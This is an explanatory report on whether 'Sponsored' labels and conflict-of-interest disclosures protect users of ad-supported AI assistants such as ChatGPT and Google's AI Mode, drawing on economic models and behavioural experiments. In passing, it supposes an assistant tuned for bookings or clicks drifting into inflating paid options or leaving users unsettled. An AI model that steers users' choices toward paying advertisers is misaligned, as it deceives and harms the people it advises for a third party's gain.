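# Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Protect Users of Ad-Supported AI Assistants?

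## Ads in AI assistants and what a disclosure is meant to do

A traveller asks an AI assistant, a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, to suggest a hotel in Washington, and one hotel chain pays the company that runs the assistant. The traveller wants the best room for the money, but the company has a reason to prefer that the traveller book with the chain. This is a conflict of interest, because the adviser gains from a choice that may not be best for the person advised. The conflict may do no harm, since the chain's hotel may be the best one or the company may keep the payment from influencing the advice, but the traveller cannot tell from the answer alone.

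The usual safeguard is disclosure, which means telling the user that the conflict exists, through a label ("Ad", "Sponsored"), a warning or a statement in the answer. Disclosure costs little, it lets both the advertising and the free service continue, and many countries already require it by law in some form. Doctors and financial advisers have disclosed conflicts for decades, so there is a good deal of research on how people respond to the information. The question became relevant to a very large new group of people in 2026, when ChatGPT began to carry ads.

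Something close to the hotel case has already happened. Screenshots from May 2026 in Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, a paper for the advertising industry body NAI, show a user asking ChatGPT for the best things to see in Washington DC. A Hilton ad marked as sponsored appears below the answer.

### What a label may cover

The Hilton box is an ad with its own label, separate from the assistant's answer. The sightseeing tips above it may be word for word what the traveller would have seen if Hilton had never paid. Commercial interests can also influence the traveller in less visible ways.

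Promotion inside the answer is paid influence on what the assistant itself recommends or leaves out. The chain's hotel moves to the top of the list, or gets the warmer description, or a cheaper rival disappears. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, put this into a formula. Let x be the hotel, u the user's preferences, c the conversation and π whatever change to the system serves the advertiser. The commercial influence is then

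P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c),

the probability that the assistant recommends the hotel with the change in place, minus the probability without it. If the hotel turns up in 50% of answers with the payment and would have turned up in 30% without it, the influence is 20 percentage points. (A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages. In relative terms the same change is a rise of two thirds.) An auditor who can run the system both ways can estimate that difference. The traveller gets one answer and has nothing to compare it with.

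With a commission on purchases, the provider earns money when the traveller books. It may earn a commission from every hotel on the list, and would then be tempted to push the traveller to book something, or to choose whichever hotel pays the higher rate. Snyder points out that such arrangements are harder for users to see than an ordinary ad.

Finally, a provider may favour its own products. A company with both an assistant and a travel-booking service can send the traveller to its own service. No advertiser pays for this, so a "Sponsored" label would be inaccurate. Qiu and Mei treat this as a matter for antitrust enforcement, and disclosure as the response to paid advertising. They also separate out manipulation by outsiders, such as a seller who rewrites a product description to sway the model. The provider may gain nothing from that, so it may have no conflict to disclose.

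Someone who reads "Sponsored" on the Hilton box learns that Hilton paid for the box, but not whether the provider earns a commission from a booking link in the answer. Any commission needs its own disclosure.

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test covered logged-in adults on the Free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription. The Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education tiers had no ads, and Free users could opt out if they accepted fewer daily messages. OpenAI barred ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics. The ads were labelled "Sponsored" at launch. By late June the label was "Ad", according to *ChatGPT Ads* (2026), a note on a search-marketing site.

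Advertising in ChatGPT grew quickly. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at a yearly rate of $1 billion. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, which puts ChatGPT's audience at over 1.2 billion people a week. The first ads were text with a logo and a link. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced ads with product images. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that these would appear first while users generate pictures, and that Plus and Pro subscribers would not see them.

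To choose an ad, OpenAI's system matches what advertisers have submitted with the topic of the conversation and, depending on settings, with past chats and earlier reactions to ads. Qiu and Mei, working from OpenAI's documentation, describe the process as a relevance-weighted second-price auction. The winner pays roughly what it takes to beat the runner-up, and a bid counts for more the better the ad fits the conversation. Advertisers could pay per thousand views or per click. OpenAI says that by the end of August, pay-per-click and bidding tuned to outcomes accounted for most campaigns. This matters to the conflict of interest because a company that earns from clicks has, in principle, a reason to prefer answers that leave a traveller still looking for a hotel over answers that settle the matter.

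OpenAI responds to this worry with a promise of answer independence: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It adds that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that answers will always remain "independent and unbiased", which is a broader pledge. If a commission on bookings tilted the hotel list, the sentence about ads would arguably still be true, but OpenAI would have broken the broader pledge. Snyder found the narrower wording on screen, beneath a Volkswagen ad in answer to a question about self-driving cars.

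So the user may be told both that someone has paid for this box and that the payment has not affected the answer. The second message, if true, is more valuable. Outside auditors can investigate it, but users have to take it on trust.

John Battelle, who writes about the search business, noticed another gap the day after launch. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) conceded that the ads looked harmless, much as Google's and Facebook's first ads had. But OpenAI had reserved the right to add formats and to build new ways for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT.

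On 16 September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents with select advertisers in the United States. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with a chatbot that the advertiser sponsors, without leaving ChatGPT. The user can explain what matters to them, ask follow-up questions and then follow a link to the business's website. OpenAI labels the conversation, keeps it separate from the original chat and calls it "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*).

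This does not break the promise of answer independence, since OpenAI does not count the agent's replies as ChatGPT's answers. But the label is now much more important. In February a user only had to recognise a box with a logo as an ad, whereas the traveller now has to remember, over several turns of helpful conversation inside the same app, that the agent represents the hotel.

### Google and the other providers

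Google places ads closer to the answer. Its ads can run above or below AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and in some markets within them. In May 2026, Google announced two new ad formats for AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026). Highlighted Answers can place an advertiser's product on AI Mode's own list of recommendations, such as the best language apps for a trip. For Conversational Discovery ads, Google's Gemini model writes the ad to suit the user's question. Both formats are labeled "Sponsored".

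Both also include what Google calls an "independent AI explainer", in which Gemini assesses the product next to the advertiser's own material. The word "independent" is questionable because the explainer is part of the ad. For a related shopping format in ordinary search, Google told advertisers that Gemini would write an explainer highlighting "why your product may be the right choice", which is closer to a sales pitch than a review. The same announcement said that travel companies such as Booking and Expedia would soon be able to place special offers inside a person's AI-assisted trip planning, which is almost exactly the hotel case.

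Later tests made ads even harder to tell apart from unpaid content. In September, Google tested ads that looked like normal AI Mode responses, with ordinary text links under the word "Sponsored" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*). In October, it tested a format that mixed paid and unpaid products under a line that could read "Sponsored" and "All products". Barry Schwartz, who has covered search engines for years, studied the screenshots and was still unsure whether the products under "All products" were ads (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*). Google may never release formats like these.

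The expansion of ads in Google's AI products does not itself test whether disclosures protect users. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reported in late October that Google was expanding AI Mode ads to ten more countries and, in the United States, adding them to follow-up questions. Within weeks, Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*, documented ads as late as the fourth follow-up. The Gemini app, Google's stand-alone assistant, had no ads in early December, but a job listing at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, revealed plans for ads based on users' conversations, according to Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*.

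For four other companies, Qiu and Mei compiled the official positions as of May 2026:

| Company and assistant | Position |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, Copilot | Ads below the response. The whole conversation in a session can trigger them, and an "ad voice" explains the connection. |
| Meta, Meta AI | Help with shopping, but no disclosed paid placement in the chat. Meta may use conversations to personalise ads across its other platforms. |
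| Perplexity | Users can buy products through the assistant. Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products. |
| Anthropic, Claude | No ads beside conversations, no advertiser influence on responses, no unsolicited product placement. |

Meta's arrangement complicates any theory of what ad labels do. A traveller who discusses hotels with Meta AI may see the resulting ad on another Meta service, where a label can mark the ad as paid but may not connect it to the conversation.

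Qiu and Mei concluded that the major providers kept a visible boundary between ads and answers. That is a fair description of ChatGPT's original ads. It fits Google less well, now that a paid entry can appear in the list of recommendations, distinguished only by its label.

### From a label to a better choice

A disclosure protects the traveller only if four things happen in order. First, the traveller must notice it. Second, they must understand from it that a hotel paid, which part of the screen it paid for, and that its interests may differ from their own. Third, they must adjust by about the right amount, usually by discounting, which means giving advice less weight because its source has a conflict of interest. Fourth, they must end up with a better choice than they would have made without the label.

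The traveller can't tell from the word "Sponsored" whether or how much the payment raised the hotel's score, so they can't know how much to discount it. Suppose an unpaid assistant would score the chain's hotel 7 out of 10 for this traveller and a rival hotel 8, and the payment raises the chain's score to 9. If the traveller takes off half a point, they still book the chain's hotel, at 8.5 against 8. If they take off two points, they book the rival, which is the better hotel. But if the payment changed nothing and the chain's hotel deserves its 9, taking off two points leads them to book the worse hotel.

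A label can therefore lower trust without protecting users. If OpenAI keeps its promise, advertising gives the traveller no reason to discount ChatGPT's answer, and a label that makes people wary of the answer as well as the ad makes them less likely to take good advice.

Steady user trust doesn't show that ads in AI assistants are harmless. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed the ads. This could be because the ads were harmless or because users barely noticed them. The same two explanations fit Google's claim, relayed by Sood, that people click on AI Mode ads about as often as on regular product results. Google also cites a survey in which 75% of respondents reported faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode. But the respondents were online shoppers who already used Google's AI search features for shopping,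 and their confidence doesn't show whether they bought the right thing.

Academic studies may also measure only one of the four steps. Asking people to point out the ad measures noticing. Asking what the label means measures understanding. This is also the standard Snyder sets for the industry, that users should actually understand that sponsored content is sponsored. Trust ratings show whether people adjusted and in which direction, but not whether they adjusted correctly. To judge the final choice, researchers have to know which option was best. One solution is to include a dominated option, which is worse than an available alternative whatever happens, such as the same room on the same night at a higher price.

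It also matters whether researchers preregistered a study, meaning they filed their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. This makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards.

An adviser who has to disclose a conflict may give different advice from one who can keep quiet, a possibility that all four steps leave out. Economists have modelled when this change in advice helps the person advised.

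## What economic theory predicts when a biased adviser discloses

The simplest argument for disclosure is that a bias of known size does no harm, because the user can subtract it. If the traveller in the earlier hotel example knew that the payment had added two points to the chain's score, they could take off two and book the better hotel. This works as long as the adviser doesn't react to the user's correction, as with a ranking system that always adds two points to every paying hotel.

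But if travellers start taking off two points and bookings fall, a provider that earns from bookings has a reason to add four. A system tuned to produce bookings could drift into doing this without anyone planning it. Economists have studied this kind of back-and-forth for more than forty years.

### When the user knows the bias

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its usual textbook form, applied to hotels, a number θ between 0 and 1 describes how upmarket a hotel suits the traveller, from a bare hostel to a luxury suite. Every value is equally likely, and only the adviser knows θ. The adviser can send any message without penalty, and the traveller cannot check it (economists call this cheap talk). The traveller then picks a hotel at level a. The traveller's loss is (a − θ)², so large mistakes hurt disproportionately. The adviser's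 loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is the bias. The adviser wants the traveller to book a hotel that is b more upmarket than the one that suits the traveller best. Both know b, so the model assumes the bias has been fully disclosed.

Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. In every equilibrium, the adviser effectively reports only which interval θ lies in, and the traveller then picks the middle of it.

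The lengths of the intervals follow from the adviser's temptation to exaggerate. At the border between two intervals the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, so the adviser's favourite hotel, at the border plus b, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals, the first of length ℓ, the lengths add up to

Nℓ + 2N(N−1)b = 1,

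and ℓ can be positive only if 2N(N−1)b < 1. The most informative equilibrium has the largest N that satisfies this. There is always also an equilibrium in which the adviser babbles and the traveller ignores it, but Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the adviser learns θ, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals.

When b = 0.05, the adviser can use at most three messages, because 2·3·2·0.05 = 0.6 is below the limit of 1 and 2·4·3·0.05 = 1.2 is above it. The intervals run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. The adviser can in effect say "basic", "mid-range" or "upmarket", and "upmarket" covers more than half of all cases. When b = 0.3, even two messages are too many, because 2·2·1·0.3 = 1.2. The adviser then sends the same message whatever θ is, so it conveys no information about θ. The same happens at any bias of 0.25 or more.

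*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark that puts language models in the adviser's role, calculates the traveller's average loss as ℓ²/12 when the adviser's message narrows the answer to an interval of length ℓ. For an adviser with bias b = 0.05, the overall average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 when the adviser conveys nothing, so a mildly biased adviser is still well worth listening to. The adviser's own loss is the traveller's plus b², which means that vague messages hurt both sides. A provider that could bind itself to honest answers would sometimes want to do so. This is the economic argument for a promise of answer independence, if users have grounds to believe it.

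A traveller who knows the adviser's bias, b, still can't correct for it. Suppose the adviser gave exact figures and the traveller subtracted 0.05 from each. The adviser would then add 0.10. If the traveller subtracted 0.10, the adviser would add 0.15, and so on without end. The exchange settles only when the messages are so coarse that the next one up would push the traveller further than even the adviser wants. By then, travellers at 0.5 and 0.9 get the same message, and knowing b doesn't help a traveller tell which value is theirs because the message doesn't contain that information.

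A credulous traveller who booked whatever level the adviser named would overshoot by at most 0.05 and lose at most 0.0025, about a sixth of what the well-informed traveller loses. If disclosure turns credulous travellers into well-informed ones, it therefore makes them worse off. But this result depends on b staying at 0.05, and whoever pays the adviser may well want to pay for a larger b once they see how credulous the travellers are.

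Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett (2026), in *Querying with Conflicts of Interest*, applied the same reasoning to product search, where the user sends the message and the website interprets it. They searched a shopping site for headsets with a maximum price of $19, and the second result cost $21. This one example doesn't prove that the site deliberately departed from the request, but in their model a website would have reason to. In their simplest case, the site earns an extra commission when it ranks the expensive product first and suffers a loss when the user is dissatisfied. The user's request can influence the ranking only if the commission is smaller than the loss; otherwise, the site puts the expensive product first whatever the user asks for.

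Repeated dealings soften the result. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), a patient adviser and a patient user can settle on an arrangement in which the user learns θ and accepts a choice above it by at most half of b. People do consult assistants repeatedly, but many never find out whether another hotel would have been better, and it is hard to hold an adviser to such an arrangement without that feedback.

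### When the user doesn't know which way the adviser leans

In practice users rarely know the adviser's bias, b. Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared mandatory disclosure of the bias with a regime in which the user can learn about it only from what the adviser chooses to say. They showed that in many cases both user and adviser do better without mandatory disclosure. Hiding the bias lets the more biased kind of adviser communicate more precisely, and where advisers lean in opposite directions it may help the less biased kind do so too.

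For example, suppose an upmarket chain pays half of all advisers and a budget chain pays the other half, so that an adviser's bias b is either +0.3 or −0.3. With disclosure, the traveller knows which chain pays the adviser. Since both biases are greater than 0.25 in magnitude, neither type of adviser can convey any information, and the traveller's loss is 0.083.

Without disclosure, an adviser can credibly send two messages, "spend more" and "spend less". The adviser with the upward bias says "spend more" whenever θ is above 0.2, and the one with the downward bias only when θ is above 0.8. A traveller who hears "spend more" can't tell which way the adviser is biased, but can infer that θ is more likely to be high, so the best response is 0.66. After "spend less" it is 0.34. The traveller's loss falls to 0.058, and the advisers do better too. Disclosure would remove these gains, because the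 traveller can believe the message only while thinking that the adviser might lean the other way.

These travellers know that every adviser is biased and how likely each direction of bias is, but not which way their own adviser leans. The result therefore doesn't support hiding commercial interests from people who don't know that such interests exist.

A different problem arises when advisers can stay silent but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes these models from cheap talk, and they may fit better where false claims are easy to catch. In *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022), the adviser sometimes doesn't know the answer. If an assistant has no information about street noise at a hotel and the traveller knows of no conflict, the traveller assumes average noise. A traveller who learns that the hotel pays the assistant suspects it of hiding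 a noise problem and marks the hotel down too far. Disclosure can then hurt the user even though the bias is small.

### When sellers choose how much to pay

So far b has been a fixed number. In advertising, somebody sets it. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, a draft of an article published the following year, let two sellers compete for an adviser's recommendation. Seller A pays the adviser a commission f_A per sale and seller B pays f_B. The adviser privately forms a belief q, the probability that A's product suits this customer better. The adviser also has something to lose from a bad match, such as a fine, some reputation or a clear conscience, worth w in money. The adviser recommends A whenever q is at least

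q* = 1/2 − (f_A − f_B)/(2w).

If A pays the adviser a $30 commission, B pays $10 and a bad match costs the adviser $100, the adviser recommends A whenever the probability that A suits the client is above 0.4, even if B is somewhat more likely to suit. If a bad match costs only $25, the threshold drops to 0.1. The bias depends on the gap between the commissions relative to the adviser's loss from a bad match.

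Disclosure leads both sellers to pay the adviser lower commissions. A customer who sees A's commission go up infers that the adviser now recommends A on weaker grounds, and will pay less for A's product. If the commission is hidden, the customer can't react to the increase. But lower commissions don't necessarily improve the advice. If the two sellers have the same costs, their commissions equal each other with or without disclosure, so the threshold stays at one half and the advice doesn't change. The customer doesn't gain from the lower commissions either, since in this model the sellers charge as much as the customer is willing to pay.

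If A can produce more cheaply than B, A has a bigger margin, so it pays a higher commission and gets more recommendations. Up to a point this is efficient, because efficiency here counts production costs as well as the match. Disclosure cuts A's commission by more than B's and shifts recommendations towards B. This raises efficiency when w is below a critical level, which is above zero, because advisers with little to lose would otherwise push A too hard. Disclosure makes no difference to efficiency at that level and lowers it above that level. A cap on commissions does not change the advice if A and B have equal costs. If their costs differ, a cap low enough to bind always lowers efficiency when commissions are already disclosed, but some intermediate cap is best when they are hidden.

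If travellers using an ad-supported assistant seldom learn that the other hotel was better, bad matches do the provider little harm, so w is low and disclosure is the better policy under the model. Ottaviani made the same distinction for human brokers in Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, saying that disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation doesn't matter, but that reputation does matter in most cases.

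Amaral-Garcia, Calzolari and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency and competition for influence*, found that disclosure makes decisions more polarised when several payers pull decision-makers in different directions. Disclosure allows each payer to build a separate sphere of influence, where rivals no longer offset its efforts.

### Wary and naive customers

Customers in the commission model work out exactly how payments affect the advice, even when the payments are hidden, but many real customers don't. *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2010) therefore compares such "wary" customers with "naive" ones, who believe that the adviser cares only about finding the right product. In its model, a single seller offers a premium product, the alternative is a basic one, and the adviser must put in effort to learn which suits the customer.

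When customers are naive, the seller and the adviser earn most by giving the advice away and recovering the money through a higher price and commission. Customers see the price but underestimate how often the adviser will tell them to pay it. An adviser with little enough to lose learns nothing about the customer and always recommends the premium product, which makes the advice worthless. Ad-supported assistants also give free advice that sellers pay for. This business model alone doesn't prove that anyone is being fooled, because wary customers may also pay for advice partly through commissions.

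The effect of each policy depends on the type of customer:

| Customers | Mandatory disclosure | Commission ban |
|---|---|---|
| Wary | No effect | Fewer suitable purchases, customers no better or worse off |
| Naive, and the adviser has little to lose from a bad match | Customers better off, more suitable purchases | Customers better off, more suitable purchases |

The ban does harm in the first row because a commission gives the adviser a reason to find out whether an unusual product fits. Without the commission, an adviser who already expects the basic option to be right has little reason to look further. If the adviser's knowledge is fixed in advance, a ban has no effect on wary customers. In this model, disclosure produces larger total gains across everyone than a ban does, even when the customers are naive.

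That ranking depends on Inderst and Ottaviani's assumption that disclosure makes naive customers wary, and that a general warning is enough. In their model, a wary customer estimates the bias correctly, but the word "Sponsored" may not tell people enough to do that. In *Financial Advice* (2012), they acknowledged that customers may not take in a disclosure during a persuasive conversation, in which case a cap or a ban may be necessary. They also cited a survey of about 6,000 people in Europe who had recently bought investments, in which more than half thought that advisers or sellers' own staff gave completely independent advice. They still had little doubt that disclosure benefits such customers overall, and expected some of the perverse effects seen in experiments to fade as people got used to the rules.

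Wary customers can also protect naive ones. Everyone gets the terms they would get if all customers were wary, provided that the seller must make everyone the same offer, all customers accept it, and the adviser has little to lose from a bad match. The protection weakens when sellers can tailor their offers. An assistant that learned from a conversation how wary a user is could, in principle, treat wary and naive users differently.

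### Keeping count of the error

The models disagree about disclosure largely because they make different assumptions about how the adviser and the user react to it. For reading the experiments, a simple account is enough:

user's error = original bias + bias added because of disclosure − user's discount.

Suppose a hotel room is worth $100 to a traveller. Without disclosure, the assistant values it at $104 and the traveller believes this, so the error is $4. With disclosure, the assistant raises its figure to $107, and the suspicious traveller subtracts $2 to arrive at $105. The error grows to $5, even though the traveller was right to adjust downward.

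With other numbers, disclosure reduces the traveller's error. If the inflation rises only to $5 and the traveller takes off $4, the error shrinks to $1. Disclosure can also reduce the bias itself, as when sellers respond by cutting the commissions that tilt the advice. If the inflation falls to $3, a discount of $2 also brings the error down to $1.

If the original bias is positive and the user didn't discount the advice before, disclosure reduces the error when the discount is larger than the added bias but smaller than the added bias plus twice the original bias. In the first example, the discount must be between $3 and $11. If there is no original or added bias, the error equals the discount. Experiments have measured both the added bias and the discount, though not always in the same study.

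The account covers only the average error. In the Crawford-Sobel equilibrium, the traveller's average error is exactly zero because choices that are too high and too low cancel out. The whole loss comes from vague messages, so an experiment that compared only average estimates would not detect it.

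## Experiments on whether disclosure makes advisers more biased

Whether disclosure helps a traveller depends partly on how it changes the adviser's bias. In theory, it could make the adviser much more biased, have no effect, or make the adviser less biased. Most experiments on the question build on one that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes it in full.

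### The jar of coins

The researchers recruited 147 students and assigned each to be an estimator or an adviser. Estimators had to guess the value of the coins in six jars, which each held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and didn't know the range. Before guessing, each estimator received a written suggestion from an anonymous adviser.

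Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing if they were more than $5 off. One group of advisers earned money on the same terms. The others had a conflict of interest because they earned money only if the estimator guessed too high, starting at $1 for a guess 50 cents to $1 over and rising to $5.50 for one more than $5 over. For half of these advisers, the estimator saw a line in large bold type under the suggestion disclosing that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator's guess was. All advisers also gave a private best guess, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could measure how far each suggestion departed from what the adviser believed.

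| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

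Conflicted advisers' suggestions exceeded their own private guesses by $7.10 with disclosure and by $3.32 without it. Disclosure raised the suggestions by $4.00 and the estimators' guesses by $1.33, so estimators seem to have discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

The increases in exaggeration and in error were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce gaps that large less than 5% of the time, the conventional threshold. The changes in earnings narrowly missed that threshold, at 5.2% for estimators and 7% for advisers. The experiment's best-known result, that the people disclosure was meant to protect earned less and their advisers earned more, therefore has the weakest statistical support.

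The jars were worth $18.16 on average, so the table also shows that estimators who received the disclosure were almost exactly right on average. People tend to undervalue jars of coins, and inflated advice pushed their estimates back up towards the true value. Their individual errors still grew, but guesses that were too high and too low cancelled out in the average. Cain acknowledges that an estimator who sensibly discounted inflated advice could end up further from the right answer, which makes the jars a poor test of whether discounting protects people. This doesn't affect the finding about exaggeration, which compares advisers' advice with their own private guesses.

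Cain therefore also reports an experiment with a more familiar task, in which 261 people, paired as advisers and estimators, worked on the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers knew the tax assessments and the prices of comparable homes. Each pair stayed together for four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers exaggerated by $31,351 without disclosure and by $51,562 with it. Estimators discounted the advice by about $14,000 more when the conflict was disclosed, which didn't make up for the extra $20,000 of exaggeration. Estimators' earnings fell from $1.37 to 87 cents per house, and this time the drop was significant.

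### Why advisers exaggerate more

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tried to distinguish two explanations for why disclosure can make advisers more biased. In strategic exaggeration, advisers inflate their advice to offset how much they expect recipients to discount it. In moral licensing, advisers feel freer to give biased advice because the recipient has been warned. The difference matters for AI assistants because only moral licensing requires the adviser to have a conscience.

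Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, concede that strategic exaggeration is puzzling, because an adviser who gains from bias and has no scruples should exaggerate as much as possible even without disclosure. But in the coin experiment, conflicted advisers earned nothing extra once the guess was more than about $5 too high. An adviser aiming for that point who expected the guesser to discount the advice by $3 had a good reason to add $3.

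The evidence for strategic exaggeration was mixed. Among advisers who changed their advice when they learned of the disclosure, many made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they thought obvious exaggeration would backfire. Loewenstein and colleagues considered the evidence for moral licensing stronger. Participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone on purpose if a disclosure came first. These judgements show that disclosure can serve as an excuse, but not that guilt had been restraining the advisers in the coin experiment.

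Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure. They tested both explanations for why disclosure might make advisers more biased and found no evidence for either. Advisers didn't expect people to react drastically to a disclosure, and they didn't find deception more acceptable with one.

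Licensing has also lost some of its support from elsewhere in psychology. Cain and colleagues had drawn on a broader literature in which people who have just done something good feel entitled to do something bad. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), including Moore, reran a random selection of those experiments online with samples two and a half times as large. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the replications. The opposite pattern, in which good behaviour leads to more good behaviour, was more common in the replications, at 20%. These experiments didn't test licensing by disclosure, where the excuse is a warning instead of a good deed, but their results mean that the general theory no longer provides much support for it.

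The evidence for the behaviour is stronger than the evidence for its explanations. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one direct replication of the 2011 work, by Sunita Sah in 2019. Sah again found that advisers gave more biased advice with disclosure, but found little or no sign that the people advised made higher or less accurate estimates. On this evidence, it is fairly well established that disclosure makes advisers more biased, at least when nothing restrains them, but less certain that it harms the people they advise.

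### When advisers can refuse the conflict

Advisers in the coin and house experiments could not avoid the conflict of interest, but a doctor can turn down a drug company's money, and an AI company can decide not to sell ads. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when advisers have that choice.

In the first version, the conflict was unavoidable. Each of 97 advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that 409 were filled. The person they advised saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for an estimate within 10 of the right number. The adviser earned $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Disclosure made the advice more biased, raising the average overstatement from 29 dots to 92. The share of advised people who got the answer right fell from 28% to 13%, although that drop wasn't quite statistically significant.

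The second experiment differed only in letting advisers choose between $5 if the estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 option, which gave them a conflict of interest, but only 33% did when they knew they would have to disclose it. Advice was on average 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 with it, and the share of correct answers rose from 14% to 35%.

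Most of the advisers who refused the conflict gave ethical reasons, which fits the fact that refusing cost them money. Those who refused earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted. Among advisers who accepted, disclosure made no significant difference to the advice. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people who have chosen a conflict themselves find it harder to feel that a warning licenses biased advice. This explanation is little more than a guess, because only 17 of the advisers who accepted were in the disclosure condition.

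A third experiment, with 248 advisers, had the same result. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 16% when disclosure was mandatory. When disclosure was voluntary, 20 of 85 advisers (24%) accepted it, a share similar to that under mandatory disclosure. All 65 who refused the conflict chose to tell the person they were advising. More surprisingly, 11 of the 20 who accepted it also chose to disclose it.

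The researchers helped voluntary disclosure work in this experiment by telling people whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose. In ordinary life, people often don't notice when information is missing. Sah and Loewenstein cite research showing that films released without press screenings earn more than films with bad reviews, since some cinemagoers don't ask why there are no reviews. If users are equally unlikely to wonder why an assistant doesn't mention commissions, voluntary disclosure will put less pressure on providers than it put on these advisers.

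### Fines, reputations and rivals

In the coin experiment, advisers also faced no penalty for bad advice. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, introduced one in an experiment with 101 pairs of students. A client had 100 points, worth $10, and could invest any number of them. The investment doubled if the client predicted a hidden number to within 10, and lost half its value otherwise. The adviser knew the number was between 26 and 50, and earned a bonus of 40% of whatever the client predicted, as long as the client invested something. In some sessions the client could also commit to fining the adviser 25 points if the advice was more than 10 away from the true number. This cost the client 10 points if the investment failed, and brought nothing in return.

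Without disclosure, advice was about 20 away from the unbiased figure, whether or not clients could impose fines. With disclosure alone, it was 15 away, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With both disclosure and fines, it was 10 away, and clients made better predictions and earned 134 points, compared with 93 to 112 in the other conditions.

Disclosure alone didn't make advisers more biased here. Church and Kuang's explanation is that clients could refuse to invest, so an adviser who wanted the bonus had to look trustworthy first. In the sessions without fines, 22% of clients who knew about the adviser's bonus invested nothing, compared with none of those who didn't know.

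The fines worked surprisingly well given how rarely clients used them. With disclosure, only 15% of clients chose to fine a bad adviser, so an adviser could expect to lose less than 4 points for bad advice, while talking a client up by 40 earned 16. The advisers may have overestimated how likely clients were to punish them. If so, the effect could fade with experience.

Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, reproduced the original increase in bias, but the increase shrank or even reversed as participants gained experience and could build reputations. Their earlier working paper, *Disclosing conflict of interest* (2006), had suggested that the increase might arise only because participants were inexperienced. However, reputations formed more easily without disclosure. Cain had found no benefit from feedback on the coin jars, but that experiment had only six rounds.

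Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added competition between advisers and got a less encouraging result. Groups of two clients and two advisers played 29 rounds. Each client had to pick one of two jars of coins without seeing either, and relied on one adviser's estimates of both. Clients rated their advisers from one to five stars and could use the ratings when choosing an adviser. An adviser earned 75 cents for each client who chose them and 50 cents more if that client picked jar A. An extra star raised an adviser's chance of being chosen by about 32 percentage points.

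Without disclosure, advisers didn't favour jar A. They valued the same jar 11 cents lower when it was jar A than when it was jar B, which is effectively no difference. With disclosure, they valued it 52 cents higher as jar A. Deck and Tracy conclude that disclosure introduced a bias that reputation had prevented.

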